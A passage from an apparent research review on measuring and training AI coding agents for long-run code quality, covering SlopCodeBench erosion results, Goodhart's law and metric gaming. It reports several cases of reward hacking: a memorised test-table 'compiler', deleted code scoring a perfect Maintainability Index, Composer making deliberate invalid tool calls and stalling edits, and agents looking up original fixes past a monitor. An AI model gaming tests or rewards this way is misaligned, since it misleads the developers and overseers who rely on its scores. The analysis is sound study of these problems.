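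The comparison of rates is weaker because the steps aren't equivalent. The paper concludes that agents accumulate erosion five times as fast as people and verbosity about seven times as fast. But each checkpoint adds a whole set of features to a small program, and even late in a problem, agents changed a number of lines equal to 29.5% of the code. Two sampled commits to a large project may differ by much less. Agents and people were fairly close in how often verbosity rose at all.

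Most of the gap in erosion between agents and people probably exists from the first checkpoint. Erosion rises by 0.026 per step, and an average problem has between five and six checkpoints, so the rise adds about 0.12 by the end. The full gap is 0.34. Some of the initial gap may come from differences in the type of program. Many of the agents' problems involve writing a small command-line tool, where one function often handles all the commands, whereas the human sample includes web frameworks and scientific libraries. Having people solve the same 36 problems would settle the question, but nobody has done this.

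High verbosity isn't always a fault. Hugging Face's Transformers library scores 0.451, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models.

The recent human code may also include some written by AI. In 321 repositories with enough commits before and after January 2024, typical verbosity rose by 0.002 and erosion by 0.014. The rise in verbosity is far below what an agent adds in a single checkpoint, but the rise in erosion is about half of what an agent adds, although the paper describes both as far below.

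### Whether instructions slow the decline

The basic prompt instructs the agent to satisfy the specification completely and adds, "That is all you need to do." An agent could reasonably take this as permission to ignore quality. Orlanski and colleagues therefore tested two other prompts on three models. The "anti-slop" prompt calls for clean code without oversized functions, heavy nesting or needless checks, and the "plan-first" prompt calls for planning before writing and refactoring afterwards. The agent received the instructions again at every checkpoint.

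The table shows how results changed from the basic prompt to the anti-slop prompt, averaged over all checkpoints:

| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Strict passes | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% | $0.66 → $0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% | $0.72 → $0.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% | $1.51 → $1.68 |

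Erosion fell by 34% to 57%. The plan-first prompt had a smaller effect, lowering erosion by 0.10 to 0.21. The paper is inconsistent about how much the prompts improved the first version of the code. The abstract reports an improvement of up to a third, but a later passage reports a drop in erosion of up to 62.3%.

The paper's main conclusion is that prompts improve the starting point but not the rate of decline, which stayed at an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. In the one exception, GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt, the code was in better condition at the end than at the start. All three models come from OpenAI, so the conclusion may not apply to other companies' models.

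Starting with less eroded code still helps a lot. At the average rate of 0.026 per checkpoint, code that starts 0.22 lower in erosion would take more than eight checkpoints to reach the other code's starting level, which is longer than any problem in the benchmark. The prompt may reduce correctness, since GPT-5.5's strict passes fell from 29 checkpoints to 18. But one of the other two models lost no strict passes and the other lost three, so it isn't clear that the prompt generally makes agents less accurate.

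More specific feedback can stop the rise in erosion. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) ran four newer models on 35 of the problems. After each turn in which the agent changed code, a tool listed the changed functions with a complexity above 6 and prompted the agent to simplify them. Erosion then stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint. With a general reminder without measurements, it ended between 0.05 and 0.70, depending on the model.

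Much of the improvement came from splitting functions, which can lower erosion without simplifying the logic. The improvement brought no detectable gain in correctness. When agents received reports on both complexity and test coverage, the share of hidden tests they passed was 1.7 percentage points lower than with the reminder alone (95% confidence interval −3.6 to +0.1). Chapados and colleagues suspect that the programs are too small, and the series of changes too short, for good structure to help.

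### Results for newer models

Companies have replaced most of the models in the original paper. Snorkel AI, which funds the benchmark, lists 34 runs on its public results page, *SlopCode Bench*, including some with newer models. The page does not yet include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

| Model and effort | Strict | Isolated | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
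|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 0.66 | 0.38 | $3.84 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, medium | 14.8% | 29.1% | 0.70 | 0.22 | $0.91 |
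| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 29.1% | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |

GPT-6 Astra has the highest strict score, but it passed only three more checkpoints than GPT-5.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Models may still be improving, since an agent that passes 98 of a checkpoint's 100 tests still fails it under strict scoring. Chapados and colleagues, who count the share of tests passed instead, describe scores on this benchmark as close to their ceiling.

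Erosion has not clearly improved either. Four of the seven newer runs in the table are at 0.66 or above, and only Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower than GPT-5.5. Extra effort reduced erosion for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but it cost three to four times as much.

The verbosity scores are less reliable. Snorkel AI's page now lists GPT-5.5's verbosity as 0.319, up from 0.269 in an earlier version, and the number of rules has grown from 137 in the paper to 205. The page also reports that rules flag 89% of GPT-5.5's lines, which is inconsistent with a score of 0.319 because verbosity is defined to count every flagged line.

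Kadam (2026) reports more encouraging results in *Beyond Passing Tests*. Across thirteen current models, those that solved more tasks on DeepSWE, a separate benchmark of long programming tasks, had much lower erosion on SlopCodeBench (correlation −0.97). Part of this correlation may come from three weaker open models that rank near the bottom of every agent benchmark. Comparing them with leading models provides little evidence of whether each new leading model writes better-structured code than the last.

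The two sources also report different erosion scores for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.36 in Kadam and 0.704 on Snorkel AI's page. Different settings could explain much of this gap, since changing only the effort setting moved Claude Opus 5.5's score from 0.70 to 0.50. Erosion scores are therefore comparable only between runs with the same prompt, tools and effort.

### Benchmarks that start from existing code

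SWE-CI, another 2026 benchmark, has agents maintain real projects using tasks taken from the commit histories of public repositories. The agent's changes carry over to the next task. This is closer to most professional work than building a program from nothing. Orlanski and colleagues object that the agent inherits a human design, so it never faces the consequences of its own early choices. The tasks also depend partly on tests or on the known solution, which can hint at the right design, and a model may have seen the project's later code during training. SWE-CI is therefore better for testing whether agents can maintain a sound codebase, and SlopCodeBench is better for testing whether they can create one.

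MaintainCoder (2025) uses a team of agents to write code that should be easy to change, and tests them on more than 200 changed versions of 50 programming problems. Each change is separate, so errors can't accumulate as they do in SlopCodeBench. It reports that with the model DeepSeek-V3, at least one of five attempts succeeded on 62.5% of the changed tasks. Kadam's re-run gave 59.9%.

Kadam also tested MaintainCoder with Gemma 4 31B, using a static-analysis score out of 10. MaintainCoder's code scored 7.77, compared with 6.83 for a single ordinary attempt. However, choosing the best of eight ordinary attempts gave 7.82 with a similar number of model calls, so MaintainCoder's team of agents may add little beyond the extra attempts.

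### How far the results apply to real projects

SlopCodeBench omits most of what normally keeps a codebase healthy, such as reviewers who ask for a 240-line function to be split and users who report bugs. It also excludes problems that didn't test design decisions or that leading agents could solve in one go, so the remaining problems are harder than typical work. In other ways the benchmark is easier than real development, because the specifications are carefully written and each program goes through at most eight stages, while a real codebase may go through thousands of changes.

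Chapados and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on real projects. They ran the same four models on SWE-EVO, a benchmark in which an agent updates a published project to its next release. The projects started with an average erosion of 0.33, almost the same as the human average in SlopCodeBench. With only the general reminder, each model changed erosion by less than 0.001 on average, because existing code made up most of the project. The test covered only one release from each starting point, so small changes could still add up over years.

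Results from real repositories partly match those from SlopCodeBench. He et al. and Agarwal et al. found that complexity rose after projects adopted AI tools, but duplication changed little, whereas it nearly doubled in SlopCodeBench. Code review may explain some of the difference, since people can reject repeated code before merging it.

The results therefore apply best to programs that agents build from the start and that nobody reads closely, such as the application in the Thoughtworks experiment. For established projects with regular review, SlopCodeBench shows which bad habits reviewers should look for, but its rates of decline don't predict how quickly those projects will decline. A useful next experiment would clean up an agent's program halfway through a problem, without changing what it does, and have agents finish the remaining checkpoints from both versions. If they passed more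 tests or spent less on the clean version, the difference would show how much of the later difficulty comes from the agent's earlier code.

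## Which measures resist gaming

In most of the studies so far, the developers and agents were not told how their code would be scored. But when a company sets its teams a churn target, or a laboratory trains a model to produce fewer warnings, the teams or the model can improve the number whether or not the code gets better. A measure that works well in research can therefore fail as a target.

### Goodhart's law and three ways a measure can fail

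In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The familiar version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reworded Goodhart's remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it, both in the 1990s. People now use the law to explain three failures that need different remedies.

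Some measures are poor proxies even when nobody is trying to improve the score. Kadam's review cites a study that ran two security scanners on the same AI-written programs. Bandit flagged 28% to 46% of them and CodeQL flagged 9% to 17%, so at least one scanner is a poor guide to how many programs are unsafe. The remedy is to check a measure against something more direct, such as working exploits, before relying on it.

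Other measures are informative until people are judged by them. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) links this to Campbell's law, which describes a similar effect in social systems under pressure. Careful developers may write more comments, for example, but requiring comments doesn't make developers careful. Another example is the volume of AI-written code, which rose at one organisation in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) from about four million lines a year to a projected fifteen million a month, a 45-fold increase. One participant compared the number to a canary in a coal mine, because a jump in it deserves attention. Making it a target would encourage developers to accept more code than anyone could review.

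One way to reduce gaming is to use measures to find problems rather than to rank people. *EngThrive* (2026) describes a system at Microsoft that tracks speed, ease and quality together, and also checks that developers' experience of their work improves. The system is based on the view that productivity can't be measured for each person separately.

The third failure is reward hacking, in which a model optimised against a measure scores well without doing what the measure was meant to capture. A developer has limited time to game a measure and may be embarrassed to submit meaningless code, but training tries a huge number of variations and reinforces whatever scores well, including tricks that no developer would think of.

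An agent can do something similar while it works if it keeps revising its code against a set of tests. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured this on 30 tasks that ranged from a small data parser to a whole operating-system kernel. The agents could run visible tests that checked each feature separately. The researchers then ran hidden tests that combined the same features, and calculated:

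reward hacking gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test checks both in one query. Every agent came close to passing all the visible tests, but Claude Code's hidden score was 43 to 48 percentage points lower than its visible score. Letting agents search for longer did not reliably close the gap. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation between runs.

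In one run, the agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. That is clearly gaming, but the gap also includes honest failures, because an agent that tries to make its features work together and fails gets the same score as one that never tried. Weaker models had larger gaps, which a lack of skill would explain at least as well as more gaming. The gap is therefore better evidence that visible tests overstate quality than of how often agents cheat.

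How much harm optimisation does depends on the measure's errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a simple model:

measure = true quality + error

If the errors follow a bell curve, choosing high scores still selects better code, though the gain in quality is smaller than the gain in score. For example, if quality and error follow independent bell curves with the same spread, a change that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point above average in quality. But if very large errors are much more common than very large differences in quality, the top scores come mostly from errors, and among them a higher score can even mean worse code. A measure may therefore agree with reviewers on nearly every ordinary change and still be a bad target, because a model needs only one easy trick that earns a perfect score.

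### The cheapest way to improve each number

For each measure, the table lists the easiest way to improve its score without improving the code, how late its result arrives, and what to pair it with.

| Measure | Cheapest way to improve only the number | When it arrives | Pair it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churn | Put off a needed rewrite until day 15 | Two weeks after merge | Retention after six months |
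| Duplication | Vary each copy until the tool no longer matches it | At once | The number of places a later change has to edit |
| Complexity | Split functions until each is below the threshold | At once | Follow-on tasks, or people's ratings of sampled functions |
| Warnings | Switch off the rule, or delete the code that triggers it | At once | A different analyser and hidden tests |
| Retention | Leave bad code in place and work around it | Months | Duplication and bugs in the same files |
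| Labelled bug fixes | Describe fixes as improvements in commit messages | Weeks to months | Labels from someone who reads the code change |
| Reverts | Undo the change by hand under an ordinary message | Days to weeks | A search for lines that return to an earlier version |
| Follow-on task success | Prepare the code for tasks already known | Hours if someone sets a task, months if it arises naturally | New tasks with hidden tests, and the cost of each attempt |
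| Production incidents | Suppress errors, or count fewer problems as incidents | Hours to years | User complaints, recovery time and error masking |

Developers can use these tricks without intending to. For example, a developer who goes on holiday and doesn't rewrite the code until the third week lowers churn.

Several of these measures are usually ratios, so anyone can also improve them by adding harmless lines. If a team with 6% churn on 1,000 new lines also merges 1,000 lines of boilerplate that never needs changing, churn falls to 3%, although the team still rewrote 60 lines. Reporting the number of rewritten lines beside the percentage makes this easy to notice.

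A pair of measures is most useful when a trick that improves one worsens the other. Leaving a bad function alone improves retention, but working around it with new copies raises duplication. Suppressing errors may reduce reported incidents, but it raises GitClear's count of error masking and probably makes the remaining incidents slower to diagnose. Complexity and warnings are a weaker pair, because splitting a function can improve both.

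For production problems, *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) suggests starting with delivery measures such as change failure rate and recovery time, then adding security findings and how often people have to correct an agent's work. The added measures help if a team starts classifying fewer problems as failures.

### Lowering erosion by splitting a function

A model may need to do little to get a perfect score on structural erosion, the SlopCodeBench measure of how much complexity sits in large functions. The program in the earlier example had an erosion of 0.75 because one of its functions, with 100 lines and a complexity of 24, was above the complexity threshold of 10.

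That function contains 23 decisions, one fewer than its complexity. An agent can divide them among three functions, with 8, 8 and 7 decisions each:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the large function or its parts | 24 | 9, 9 and 8 |
| Decisions in those functions | 23 | 23 |
| Mass of functions with complexity above 10 | 240 | 0 |
| Erosion | 0.75 | 0 |

Whether the code is now clearer depends on where the agent split the function. Suppose the original function reads an order, checks it and prints a receipt. If the agent made each step a separate function and named it after that step, a developer could open only the one they need. If it instead cut the function at lines 33 and 67, called the pieces "part 1", "part 2" and "part 3", and passed a dozen variables between them, a developer would have to read all three and keep track of the variables. Erosion is 0 in both cases.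 *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (2026) warns that an agent can split functions so finely that its score improves while the code becomes harder to read.

Removing the threshold wouldn't solve the problem. If the three parts have about 33 lines each, their combined mass is about 150, down from 240, even though the program makes the same decisions. Cognitive complexity has a similar weakness, because moving each of three nested "if" statements into its own function lowers their total score from 6 to 3.

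Erosion can still be informative when agents aren't trying to lower it. Orlanski and colleagues withheld the scores from their agents, so this kind of gaming is unlikely to have affected their main results. It becomes a risk when agents receive complexity reports, as they did in Chapados and colleagues' experiment.

### Gamed quality signals in 628 studies

Kadam reviewed 628 studies, published up to October 2026, of techniques meant to make AI-written code more readable, efficient or secure. Only 70 of the studies measured any of these qualities besides the one they targeted. Among techniques with a reported gain, nearly three in ten had no result for correctness. Most of this research therefore can't show whether improving one quality made another worse.

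The review includes several cases in which a score improved and the code didn't:

| Signal | What happened |
|---|---|
| Maintainability Index, a formula based on code length and complexity | Models deleted the code, and the empty output scored 100% |
| Running time | Agents stored results inside the timing loop, so repeated runs looked faster |
| Warnings from a security scanner | Code that lost its protective checks still passed, because no rule looks for a missing check |
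| A quality score used alone as a training reward | The model learned to write empty code or comments |

In the scanner case, adding the scanner as a gate raised the rate of hidden security decline from 12.5% to 20.8%.

In one study, reviewers rejected 55% of revisions that had passed CodeQL's checks, and Kadam counts this as gaming too. This is weaker evidence, because a reviewer may reject a revision that fixes the problem but is clumsy or changes something else. Also, only one reviewer labeled each revision.

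A tool can overstate a real improvement when its own reports guided the changes. In one study, GPT-4 revised its programs using reports from Bandit. The share that Bandit flagged fell from 40.2% to 7.4%, a drop of 82%. The share flagged by CodeQL, which had not supplied the feedback, fell from 17.9% to 7.7%, a drop of 57%. The programs probably became safer, but by less than Bandit measured.

These cases show that gaming happens with many kinds of signal, but not how often, because most of the studies didn't test for it. The review also used a language model to screen studies and extract their results, which Kadam then checked. An independent coder disagreed with about a fifth of the recorded directions of effect. The individual cases are more reliable, because Kadam checked their numbers against the original papers.

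### Analyser feedback at an equal budget

Techniques that revise code call a model several times, so they have an unfair advantage over a single attempt. Kadam therefore ran an experiment that allowed each technique the same number of calls. The comparison most relevant to gaming used four calls per task.

With analyser feedback, the model wrote a program, and three analysis tools reported up to three problems per round. The model then revised the program, and the system kept a revision only if it passed the public tests and had fewer problems. With best-of-four, the model made four separate attempts. The system discarded those that failed the public tests and chose the one with the fewest problems, counting serious problems more heavily.

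Kadam then used SonarQube to count maintainability issues per 1,000 lines. Claude Opus 5.5, as judge, rated readability and maintainability from 1 to 5, with a control for code length.

| Model | Issues: one attempt | Issues: best-of-four | Issues: feedback | Judge: one attempt | Judge: best-of-four | Judge: feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 | 15.3 | 7.8 | 4.30 | 4.73 | 4.53 |
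| gpt-oss-120b | 29.2 | 21.8 | 11.3 | 3.55 | 3.92 | 3.75 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 26.5 | 19.2 | 10.2 | 3.74 | 4.48 | 3.94 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 28.9 | 20.7 | 10.8 | 3.96 | 4.27 | 3.84 |

Feedback left about half as many issues as best-of-four, but the judge rated its code lower on all four models. The judge still preferred feedback's code to a single attempt on three of the four. So feedback didn't generally make code worse, but its gains were much smaller than you would expect from the fall in issues.

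Best-of-four also uses the analysers, but it can only choose among four programs, so it optimises their score less strongly. Averaged over the four models, it removed 27% of the issues found in a single attempt and raised the judge's score by 0.46 points. Feedback removed 62% of the issues but raised the judge's score by only 0.13 points. This pattern fits Goodhart's law, although the two methods also differ in other ways. For example, repeated revision may leave patched code, while best-of-four always submits a fresh program.

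The judge isn't a perfect measure of quality either. In other studies that Kadam reviewed, judge models changed their scores when someone only renamed variables or added comments. In this experiment the judge agreed fairly well with two people's ratings, and a second judge from OpenAI rated the feedback code lower on three of the four models. But the people rated it only 0.14 points below best-of-four, with a margin of error of about 0.26. So the evidence that feedback left the code less readable than best-of-four comes mainly from the two judges, and it is weaker than the evidence that the analysers' counts exaggerated the improvement.

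Kadam found the same gap between scores and outcomes in security, comparing 29 techniques for writing safer code with best-of-n, a reference that used about four attempts per task. Of the 29, 23 produced fewer warnings from a rule-based detector than best-of-n did, but only 6 produced a larger share of programs that worked and passed security tests. These counts ignore margins of error, so individual results may be due to chance, but the overall difference is large.

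### What makes a measure harder to game

Results such as repairs, incidents and failed follow-on tasks seem closer to what developers care about than a warning count. These results are noisy, depend on much besides the code, and can be gamed, but some ways of measuring them reduce these problems more than others.

*CodeReviewBench* (2026) ranks AI review tools by whether developers act on their suggestions. Gaming this ranking would mean changing how thousands of independent developers respond, which is much harder than switching off a warning rule. A tool could still do it by concentrating on trivial edits that people accept without much thought.

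Outcomes such as confirmed repairs are still noisy measures. A study would need about 2,500 merges in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found between the confirmed repair rates of agent merges (3.68%) and human merges (2.34%). It would need more if changes in the same project tend to fail together. A developer who merges 20 pull requests a month would take over ten years to reach 2,500. Repair rates can therefore help compare models or large groups of projects, but they are too noisy for judging one person.

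Such outcomes are also confounded, because a surge of users can cause an incident even in sound code. Randomly assigning similar tasks to two models would make such influences roughly equal between them on average.

**Follow-on tasks that are unknown when the code is written** resist gaming because an agent can't tailor its design to a requirement it has never seen. SlopCodeBench reveals its specifications in stages for this reason. CodeThread sets the same task on two versions of a program, which also reduces confounding. Researchers can reduce noise by having several agents attempt the task, without waiting months for a similar one to arise. Measuring success directly avoids relying on static measures, which mostly failed to explain the difference between agent and human code in Patel and colleagues' experiment.

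The main weakness is leakage. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) warns that agents may find the answer in a repository's later history or in tests they can read. The final tests don't detect this because they only check whether a change works. Even well-hidden tasks lose their value once they are published and models train on them, so someone has to keep writing new ones.

**A tool not used for optimisation.** The Bandit and CodeQL results show why the tool that guides an improvement shouldn't be the only one to score it. The same applies to people. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) quotes guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, that calls for regular assessment by independent assessors or by internal experts who didn't help build the system.

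A separate instrument doesn't make late outcomes less noisy, and it may miss the same problems as the first. In one study that Kadam cites, exploits succeeded against 14.5% of programs that both Bandit and Semgrep had passed. A separate instrument can also become a target indirectly. If a company tests 50 versions of a model and releases the one with the best hidden score, the company is optimising for that score even though the model never sees it. Using the instrument rarely and replacing it from time to time limits this.

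**Fixing the rules for units and windows** before seeing the data prevents analysts from choosing a way of counting that improves the result. The changing estimates for Devin showed that this choice can improve a result even when the code stays the same. Rahman and colleagues also cite a test of 3,072 reasonable ways to repeat one published analysis, in which fewer than 0.2% reproduced its result. A company that sells a coding agent could report whichever version makes its product look best.

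Fixed rules don't remove confounding, and a study with a badly chosen window will be consistently wrong. Fixed rules can also make gaming easier if the people being measured know the exact cutoff. For example, they could delay a rewrite until day 15 to avoid a 14-day window. A company could fix the method in advance but choose the measurement date at random, or report several windows every time.

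**Random human audits.** Reviewers should examine a random sample of all changes, including those that score well, because checking only flagged changes would never reveal the flaws that went unflagged. Audits catch common tricks well but often miss rare ones. If 10% of changes are gamed, a random sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one. If only 1% are, the chance is about 40%.

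Human judgements are noisy too. In Kadam's experiment, two raters agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.63. Tidy comments and familiar style may also bias raters, so they should not see the automatic score or know who wrote the code.

Repeating the audit also tests the measure. If a team's complexity score improves every month while reviewers' ratings of its code stay flat, the team has reason to stop using the score as a target, even if nobody has found how it is being gamed.

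## Using late outcomes to train coding agents

Measures of long-run health could help train agents as well as judge their code. If agents received a lower reward for changes that needed repair six months later, they might learn to write code that lasts. Current training mostly rewards code that passes tests straight away. Even training that uses reactions from real users collects them within about an hour.

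### How reinforcement learning works for coding agents

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers usually build coding tasks from past GitHub pull requests that resolved a reported issue. One round works like this:

1. The agent receives the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. It doesn't see the tests that will judge its work.
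2. It makes several separate attempts, each of which may involve many steps of reading files, editing them and running commands.
3. The training system runs the hidden tests on each result. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.
4. The system compares each reward with the group's average and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to favour the better attempts.

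The comparison in the last step is called the advantage:

advantage = reward for this attempt − average reward for the group

If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25. Each passing attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each failing one −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the task. GRPO, a widely used version of this method, also divides each advantage by the spread of the rewards. Cursor left out this step when training its coding model because dividing can magnify trivial differences between equally correct attempts, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

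Training applies the same advantage to everything the agent did in an attempt. If a passing attempt includes a needless copy of an existing function, training reinforces the copying along with the fix. Tests remain the usual reward because they run automatically and use few resources. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, recommends tests as the main reward wherever code can run, with other signals in a supporting role.

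### What a reward based on tests misses

A patch can pass every test and still be wrong. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in SWE-Gym, a public collection of training tasks. Builders of such collections check that the original developers' fix passes the tests and that the unfixed code fails them, but this doesn't show that other correct fixes will pass or that wrong ones will fail.

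The researchers collected 1,854 distinct patches that a small open model had written and that passed the tests, then had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol judge each one. They counted a patch as wrong only if both judges labelled it incorrect and a script showed that it broke something the developers' fix did not. They found that 26.1% were wrong. Both judges accepted 36.6%, and the remaining 37.3% were undetermined. Two of the researchers reviewed 15 of the wrong patches without seeing the verdicts. One agreed with the verdict on 10 and the other on 12, so the share with a real regression may be nearer a fifth. However, the rule misses patches that only partly fix the issue.

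These errors matter for long-run health because training rewards a patch that solves the immediate problem even if it breaks a nearby feature that no test covers. Someone else has to find and fix that bug later.

The opposite error, a correct fix failing a test, was possible in 55% of the 2,001 tasks they judged. One issue in pandas, a data-analysis library, called for a warning without specifying its wording, but the hidden test required the original developers' exact sentence. All eight attempts in one group added a warning, but only the two that reproduced that sentence passed. Four of the other six failed only because of the wording. Training on this group favours guessing or remembering the sentence over solving the issue.

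Replacing or repairing tasks with this second kind of error raised the trained models' scores by 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points on two benchmarks. Adding tests that caught about a quarter of the wrong patches made no detectable difference, but the benchmarks' own tests also let wrong patches pass, so the benchmarks might not show an improvement. The study used one small model and three training runs per set of tasks.

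A patch that passes the tests may still not be good enough to merge. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written pull requests without being told who had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%, so METR adjusted the AI results for this strictness. After the adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Their reasons included poor code quality, damage to other code and failure to solve the issue.

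The agents had no chance to respond to review comments, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the proportion may be different today. The maintainers were also predicting from experience which patches would cause trouble later, and nobody followed the patches to see which ones did.

One way to use such judgements in training is to rank the attempts that pass. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) has an evaluating agent inspect the passing attempts, then moves credit from the worse ones to the better ones. In the example above, the two passing attempts might receive +1.0 and +0.5 instead of +0.75 each. The total stays the same, so the incentive to pass the tests doesn't weaken. Whether this improves long-run health depends on how well the evaluator's ranking predicts later maintenance.

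### Rewards from static analysis

Static analysis gives a quality score without a human or AI judge. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, combined it with tests:

reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × share of tests passed

Quality is 1 if the analyser finds no problems and 0 if it finds any, and α sets how much quality counts. Code that doesn't run gets −1. The table gives results for a model with seven billion parameters on database tasks, where the analyser checked for queries that an attacker could hijack.

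| Training reward | Passes all tests | No flaw found | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 65% | 88% | 59% |
| Tests only | 87% | 6% | 4% |
| Analyser only | 64% | 100% | 64% |
| Tests and analyser | 86% | 100% | 86% |

Training on tests alone made the model's code far less secure. An unsafe query returns the right rows in a test just as a safe one does, so the reward did not favor the safer code the model had written before.

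Training with the analyser alone also failed. In early experiments on another dataset, it led to the empty code and comments mentioned earlier, which contain nothing to flag. The seven-billion-parameter model in the table avoided this collapse, but a much smaller model did not. After analyser-only training on general programming tasks, 99.8% of the smaller model's programs had no flagged problems, but only 4.4% passed the tests.

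The combined result is encouraging but narrow. The database test set has only 85 short tasks, and the same analyser supplied the reward and graded the result. On the general programming tasks, "quality" meant passing a type checker, which is weak evidence of how easily someone could extend the program. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) also uses an analyser's warnings as a reward, in this case Pylint's, and *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (2026) adds a score from a similar tool, Ruff, to several other rewards.

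Kadam evaluated a combined reward using measures left out of training. Training with the reward cut maintainability issues per 1,000 lines by about half on two Gemma models, compared with a single attempt before training. But people rated the resulting code only 0.07 points higher on a five-point scale than the best of four ordinary attempts, with a margin of error of about 0.26. As with analyser feedback, most of the gain appeared in the analysers' own counts.

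### Why one fixed reward stops working

Alibaba's Qwen team argues in *The Verification Horizon* that a good reward must be practical to use at scale, reflect what the user wants, and stay reliable when a model is trained against it. Tests are easy to scale and fairly hard to game, but they cover little of what users want. AI judges cover more but are easier to game. Expert reviewers cover what users want and are hard to game, but there are too few of them.

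The team found that models gamed both tests and judges. When a judge scored web pages from their source code and screenshots, models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. A judge that operated the page in a browser avoided this. When rewards came from tests, some agents searched for the original fix instead of working it out. The team added a monitor that checked what each agent had looked up and penalised suspicious attempts. Reviewers updated the monitor's list of tricks during training.

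| Average over three benchmarks | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no suspicious behaviour | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with suspicious behaviour | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The monitored model would have looked worse if judged by tests alone. But the same monitor supplied the penalty and defined suspicious behaviour, so the table would omit any trick the monitor didn't detect. The team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, and that developers must keep improving the reward too.

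They also trained a model on feedback from senior engineers at the company, using 125,528 conversations with a coding assistant. Another model labelled each of the engineers' replies as positive, negative or neutral. Excluding opening requests, 20.0% of the replies were negative and only 3.5% were positive, since satisfied users tend to move on to the next request. Training the model away from behaviour that users had rejected gave a score of 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for ordinary training on the same conversations. The feedback captures more of what people want than tests do, but it misses faults they didn't notice during the conversation.

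### Cursor's production loop

Cursor goes further and trains its model, Composer, on users' reactions to the live product. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interaction with the current version and converts users' responses into rewards. It then updates the weights, runs its test suites to check that nothing has become much worse, and releases the new version.

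The speed helps because reinforcement learning works best on attempts by the model being trained. Feedback on an older version may be about choices the current version no longer makes.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. With the version trained this way, edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses arrived 10.3% faster. Cursor reported these figures for its own product and gave no margins of error. The gain in persistence is also modest. If 80 of every 100 edits persisted before, a relative increase of 2.28% would raise that to about 82.

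Composer also learned to game the reward in two ways. The first involved tool calls, the requests an agent makes to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make one deliberately when it was likely to fail the task. If success scores +1, failure scores −1 and the chance of success is 30%, an honest attempt averages −0.4, which is worse than the 0 from a discarded example. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

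In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Asking is often right, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

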